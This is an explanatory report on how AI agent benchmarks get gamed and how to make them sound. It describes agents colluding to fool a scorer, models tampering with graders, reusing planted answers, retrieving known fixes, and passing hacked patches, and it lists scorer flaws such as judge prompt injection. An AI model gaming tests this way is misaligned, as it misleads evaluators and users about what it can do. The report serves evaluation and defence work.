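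### Agents that share what they find

Nearly all these tests run one agent at a time, but agents in use may work in large groups. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. If each agent had only a 0.1% chance of discovering an exploit alone, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 would find one. Once agents can share a discovery, the rate for isolated agents is a poor predictor of how many will use it.

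Memory has a similar effect on a single agent. When Roth and colleagues let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory, the models often needed several games to find the planted answer. After using it once, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call the habit addictive, but the shortcut also takes less work once an agent remembers where the answer is.

An experiment on groups of agents would have to separate the effect of knowing about a shortcut from the effect of seeing a teammate take it. Evaluators could tell every agent where the answer file is, then show some agents a teammate whose copied answer had passed and others a teammate who had solved the task honestly. A difference in how often the two sets of agents copied the answer would show that a teammate's behaviour influences them, in addition to any information the teammate reveals.

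### From a single rate to a soundness curve

Most of these benchmarks report a propensity at one level of pressure. Repeated sampling can turn even a small propensity into a large problem, in the same way that it multiplies a verifier's errors. Let q be the probability that an attempt takes the shortcut, and let h be the probability that an honest attempt passes. If the shortcut always passes, the share of passing attempts that used it is

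q / (q + (1 − q)h).

The table shows how often a system that keeps trying until something passes would submit a shortcut, if q is 2%.

| Attempts allowed | Honest work passes half the time | Honest work passes 2% of the time | Honest work never passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| 100 | 4% | 50% | 87% |

The three columns are identical at one attempt, so a benchmark that runs each agent once can't distinguish between them. The table also understates the danger on hard tasks because it keeps q fixed, while the experiments with harder variants suggest that q rises as honest work gets harder.

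To measure the real curve, evaluators would run the same planted shortcut at several difficulty levels and with several attempt limits. The text games already have five difficulty settings. At each point, they would report how often the agent passed honestly, passed by the shortcut, or failed. Evaluators should also run an easy version with an obvious shortcut, to check that the agent can find and use it.

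CheatBench's logs could also be used to measure pressure, by counting the rejections an agent receives before it opens the answer. An agent that opens it before submitting anything has a different problem from one that opens it after seven rejections, even if both have the same cheating rate. Plotting the share of agents that have opened the answer after each rejection would distinguish the two.

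The number of attempts must also be the same for every model. In CheatBench's software category, a task counts as cheated if any recorded attempt cheats, so extra attempts can only raise the cheating rate. An agent that cheats independently in 5% of attempts would cheat on 5% of tasks with one attempt each and on 23% with five. If the agent remembers earlier attempts, the five-attempt rate could be higher or lower, so a benchmark should test agents with and without that memory.

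## Benchmarks that saturated or rewarded gaming

Researchers planted the shortcuts in those tests, but many ordinary benchmarks contain unintended ones. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight popular benchmarks for AI agents, using an automated agent to seek the highest possible score without solving any tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored 100% on five benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

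*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, describes the method and applies it to ten benchmarks. The team's tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark computes its scores, look for flaws and build a working demonstration of them. The demonstration must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only what a model could see and do during a normal run. These demonstrations scored close to 100% on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task.

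These figures show what the scoring systems would accept. The auditing agent was looking for flaws and had the benchmark's source code, so the figures don't show how much of any published score came from such flaws.

### Flaws in the scorer and how to check for them

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes and provide a 30-item checklist. The table pairs each class with one of the recommended checks.

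| Flaw | What goes wrong | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring | Run the scorer outside the agent's container |
| Answers within reach | The agent can open the reference solutions | Keep them out of the agent's file system |
| Executing the agent's output | The scorer runs text from the agent as code | Treat all output as data |
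| Instructions to the judge | A model judge reads part of the answer as instructions | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check with fixed rules |
| Loose text matching | Answers pass because they contain the expected words somewhere | Try wrong answers that ought to fail |
| Gaps in the logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task | Submit empty answers to every task |
| Trusting the agent's files | The scorer reads results that the agent could have written | Copy the work elsewhere before inspecting it |
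| Too many permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | Grant only the access that each task needs |

Running a null agent means submitting empty answers. It takes almost no effort, and any task that gives the null agent points has a faulty scorer. But this check only detects points awarded for doing nothing, so a scorer that an agent could tamper with would pass it. The organisers also need to isolate the scorer and have someone attack the whole system before release.

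The checklist also warns against leaving crashed tasks out of the total. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20, dropping the crashes increases its score from 40% to 50%. An agent could then raise its score by crashing on tasks it expected to fail.

BenchJack found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how far a score can be inflated. One isolation failure can add up to 100 percentage points to a score, whereas 100 faulty tasks in a set of 5,000 can add at most two.

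Patching worked only where the original design was sound. After a second coding agent patched the benchmarks, nearly all of the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack usually found new ones. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already had features such as strong isolation and fixed scoring rules. Within three rounds of patching, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, although these may still have exploits that BenchJack did not find. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, most tasks remained exploitable, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign.

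### Gamed work that passes the tests

A secure scorer can still accept bad work if its tests are incomplete. The GSO (General Software Optimization) benchmark tests how well models can make real software run faster. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. To find gamed solutions, Shetty and Jain (2025) gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a description of what counts as gaming. They took the majority of several independent verdicts.

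On average, the detector classed 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts on average, and as high as 30% for OpenAI's o3. Some patches stored results for inputs that the tests were likely to use, and others gained speed by deleting features.

One patch had to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but it looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that check, so the program returns the wrong rows. No test included such a list. Like the rounding function from HumanEval, this could be a deliberate trick or a careless optimisation, so the hack rates depend on how the detector classifies such cases.

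The hacks inflated the official scores less than the 30% suggests, because most didn't produce enough speedup to count. At the 95% threshold, between 1% and 5% of attempts were successful hacks. o3 still fell from second place to sixth when the leaderboard began to penalise them.

The detector is also a verifier, and its errors are only partly known. Shetty and Jain refined it by checking hundreds of patches it flagged as hacks. This reveals false alarms, but finding the hacks it missed would require checking a sample of the patches it cleared.

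Agents find gaps in a scorer more easily when they can read it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, tampered with graders. According to Buntz, they did so in every run on certain tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the model could see the scoring function. Wang and colleagues cite a rate of more than 30% from the same report, so the 100% rate on those tasks is the extreme case.

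In a later study of coding agents, METR (2025) hid the tests to make such tampering much less likely and had people review a random run of each task. However, hiding the tests creates a different risk, because agents can't see requirements that appear only in the tests.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of coding agents after OpenAI released it in August 2024. It was meant to fix the original SWE-bench, which often rejected good solutions. Experts reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

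OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) attributes many failures on SWE-bench Verified to the benchmark itself. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. For one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that calls the function anything else fails.

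OpenAI's audit found tests that reject correct work, whereas the problem at Berkeley was tests that accept wrong solutions. Wang and colleagues wrongly cite the audit as evidence of the second problem.

The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model had struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the 362 problems OpenAI didn't audit may include more flawed ones. Even 16.4% is well above the research group Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. If nobody could solve those 82 problems from their descriptions alone, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

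A model can pass a test with a hidden requirement if it has seen the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and in its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in six months.

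To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material in training. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, since a model may have been able to solve the problems it remembered anyway.

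*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, so a benchmark can saturate within two years. Saturation also leaves fewer problems that distinguish between candidates, as with the HumanEval problems on which every candidate got the same score.

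### The successor that lasted a few months

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which had several defences against contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the public and held-out problems come from projects with strict open-source licences, which should discourage developers from training on them. A third set comes from the private code of start-ups. At launch, top models scored about 23% on the public set.

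Within eight months the best score on that set was 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit. Reviewers using AI agents judged 200 of the 731 problems to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

If all of these problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. Some had weak tests that incomplete fixes could pass, and models could also find the answers. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

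### Looking up the answer during the test

Contamination can happen during testing as well as training. The problems in SWE-bench Pro come from bugs that programmers have since fixed, and the fixes are often online or in the project's version history. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

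Jain then removed the version history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6's fell by less than one point. Composer 2.5 had the largest drop, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Composer belongs to Cursor, the coding-tool company that published the study. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in criticising public ones, but reporting the largest drop for its own model makes the study more credible.

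The 63% overstates how much the lookups mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 55% of all problems with retrieved fixes (63% of 87.1%), but blocking access lowered its score by only 14 points. If the restrictions had no other effect, the model could solve roughly three quarters of those problems without looking up the answer. However, the restrictions may also have lowered the score by blocking legitimate uses of the internet. They could not remove fixes that the model had memorised in training, so 73.0% may still be too high.

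When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes all repository history after the date of the original bug report. It still labels the benchmark "Flawed" because these restrictions don't fix faulty tests.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

Even sound tests check only part of what a software project needs. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that these projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent.

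After adjusting for that 68%, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the patches that had passed. On average, the models' merge rates were 24 points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers rejected some patches for their style and others because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study provides little evidence of what current agents could achieve with a reviewer's comments.

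FrontierCode tries to build the maintainer's judgement into the benchmark. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing both the problem and the grading criteria. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and these include qualities such as readability.

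Several of the methods address faults described above. A language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct solution isn't rejected over a function's name. The grader checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. Before a task goes into use, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes an unusual but valid one to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it.

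Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, introduced larger tasks with 43% more essential criteria. Some of these criteria test thoroughness, such as whether the agent fixed every instance of a bug when the prompt mentioned only one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
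| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a higher score, 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2. The best and worst models in the table are 11 points apart on the old version and 28 points apart on the new one. Scores can therefore bunch together long before they approach 100%.

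Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. Judging by the models on either side of it, SWE-2 might have been expected to score about 35% on version 2.0 after scoring 50% on version 1.1, but it scored 23.9%. The lower score could be because Cognition used version 1.1 to choose between versions of SWE-2 during development, or because SWE-2 is weaker on large tasks, and these scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

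FrontierCode could also be gamed. Model judges grade some of the criteria, and a system trained on their verdicts could learn what they overrate. The model that adapts the tests might also alter one until a faulty patch passes. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, but they apply the figure in one place only to wrong solutions that pass, and in another to correct solutions that fail as well. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

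### Choosing the best of many variants

A score can also be too high even when nobody has cheated and every test is sound. Developers usually train many variants of a model and release the one that scores best. This is best-of-N selection again, so it favours lucky variants as well as good ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a developer has 25 variants that would each get 50% right in the long run. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of

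√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points.

The highest of 25 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.97 standard errors above the mean. The developer can therefore expect to report about 54.4%, which is 4.4 points too high, even though all the variants are equally good.

In practice, all the variants answer the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores without separating them. If the errors have a correlation of r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.8, it is about 2 points. When the variants really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Retesting the winner on new questions gives an unbiased score in either case.

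*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Some large companies could test several private variants of a model and publish only the results they chose. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private variants in the period before it released Llama 4. Different users vote on each variant, so the errors in the variants' scores are closer to independent than they would be on a fixed set of questions. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high on average.

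Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which has a milder version of the same effect. If a model has five equally good settings with independent errors, its highest score will be on average 1.2 standard errors too high, and the overestimate is larger for models with more settings.

### Reusing a test set

The inflation grows slowly if the developer fixes all the variants in advance. With k variants and n questions, it is roughly proportional to √(log k / n). If the developer can use earlier scores to choose each submission, it can grow much faster, like √(k/n).

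A developer who knows none of the answers to 500 yes-or-no questions can score about 54% by submitting 25 sheets of random guesses and keeping the best. The developer can raise this to about 57% by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then answering each question by a majority vote of the 25 sheets. With 500 sheets, the best one scores about 57% and the majority vote scores about 79%. All of these methods would score 50% on new questions.

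Rounding the reported scores is only a partial defence. If a leaderboard reports whole percentages, a developer can no longer learn an answer by changing one prediction at a time, as Anthropic's research agents did, because one question out of 500 moves the score by only 0.2 points. But the majority vote still works, because it depends only on which sheets did better than average. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a stricter rule, under which a leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the submitter's previous best by a clear margin. This rule also hides small but real improvements.

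### What the remedies cost

Keeping the questions private prevents models from training on them or looking them up, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults. Engineers could count the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro only because they had access to the problems and tests. The questions also aren't fully private when a model runs on its developer's servers, since the developer receives every question. Splitting the benchmark into public and private parts, as Scale Labs does, is a reasonable compromise. If the two parts are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public part has probably benefited from exposure to it.

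New questions solve the problem of exposure for a while, but scores from different editions are not comparable. A model that scored 50% on FrontierCode 1.1 could be better or worse than one that scores 40% on version 2.0. Testers can solve this by running older models on the new edition, as Cognition did with the eight in the table, but not once a company has withdrawn a model. Changes to the software around the model also make scores incomparable. When Epoch AI upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it gave the benchmark a new version number and re-tested the main models.

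Limiting submissions reduces reproducibility the least, since the organisers can still publish their code and methods. In the example with 500 questions, a limit of three variants instead of 25 would cut the expected inflation from 4.4 points to 1.9. But the limit works only if the scored questions are private. If the questions and tests are public, developers can test as many variants as they like on their own computers and submit only the one that scores highest.

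Published transcripts make results easier to check. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now requires a transcript for every passing attempt and uses a model judge to look for gaming. Its organisers introduced the rule after finding that one company's agent contained encrypted solutions and that another company had uploaded the test files with its agent. They give a score of zero to any attempt that games a task and remove submissions that cheat from the leaderboard.

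However, transcripts of passing attempts don't show whether a developer ran the whole benchmark 20 times and submitted only the best run, because nothing in the submitted transcripts would look wrong. Detecting this would require developers to register each run before it starts. Transcripts also contain solutions, so publishing them contaminates the benchmark for later models. Organisers could avoid that by showing them only to auditors while an edition is in use, then releasing the transcripts, questions and tests together when the next edition replaces it. Outsiders would have to wait until then to reproduce and check the results.
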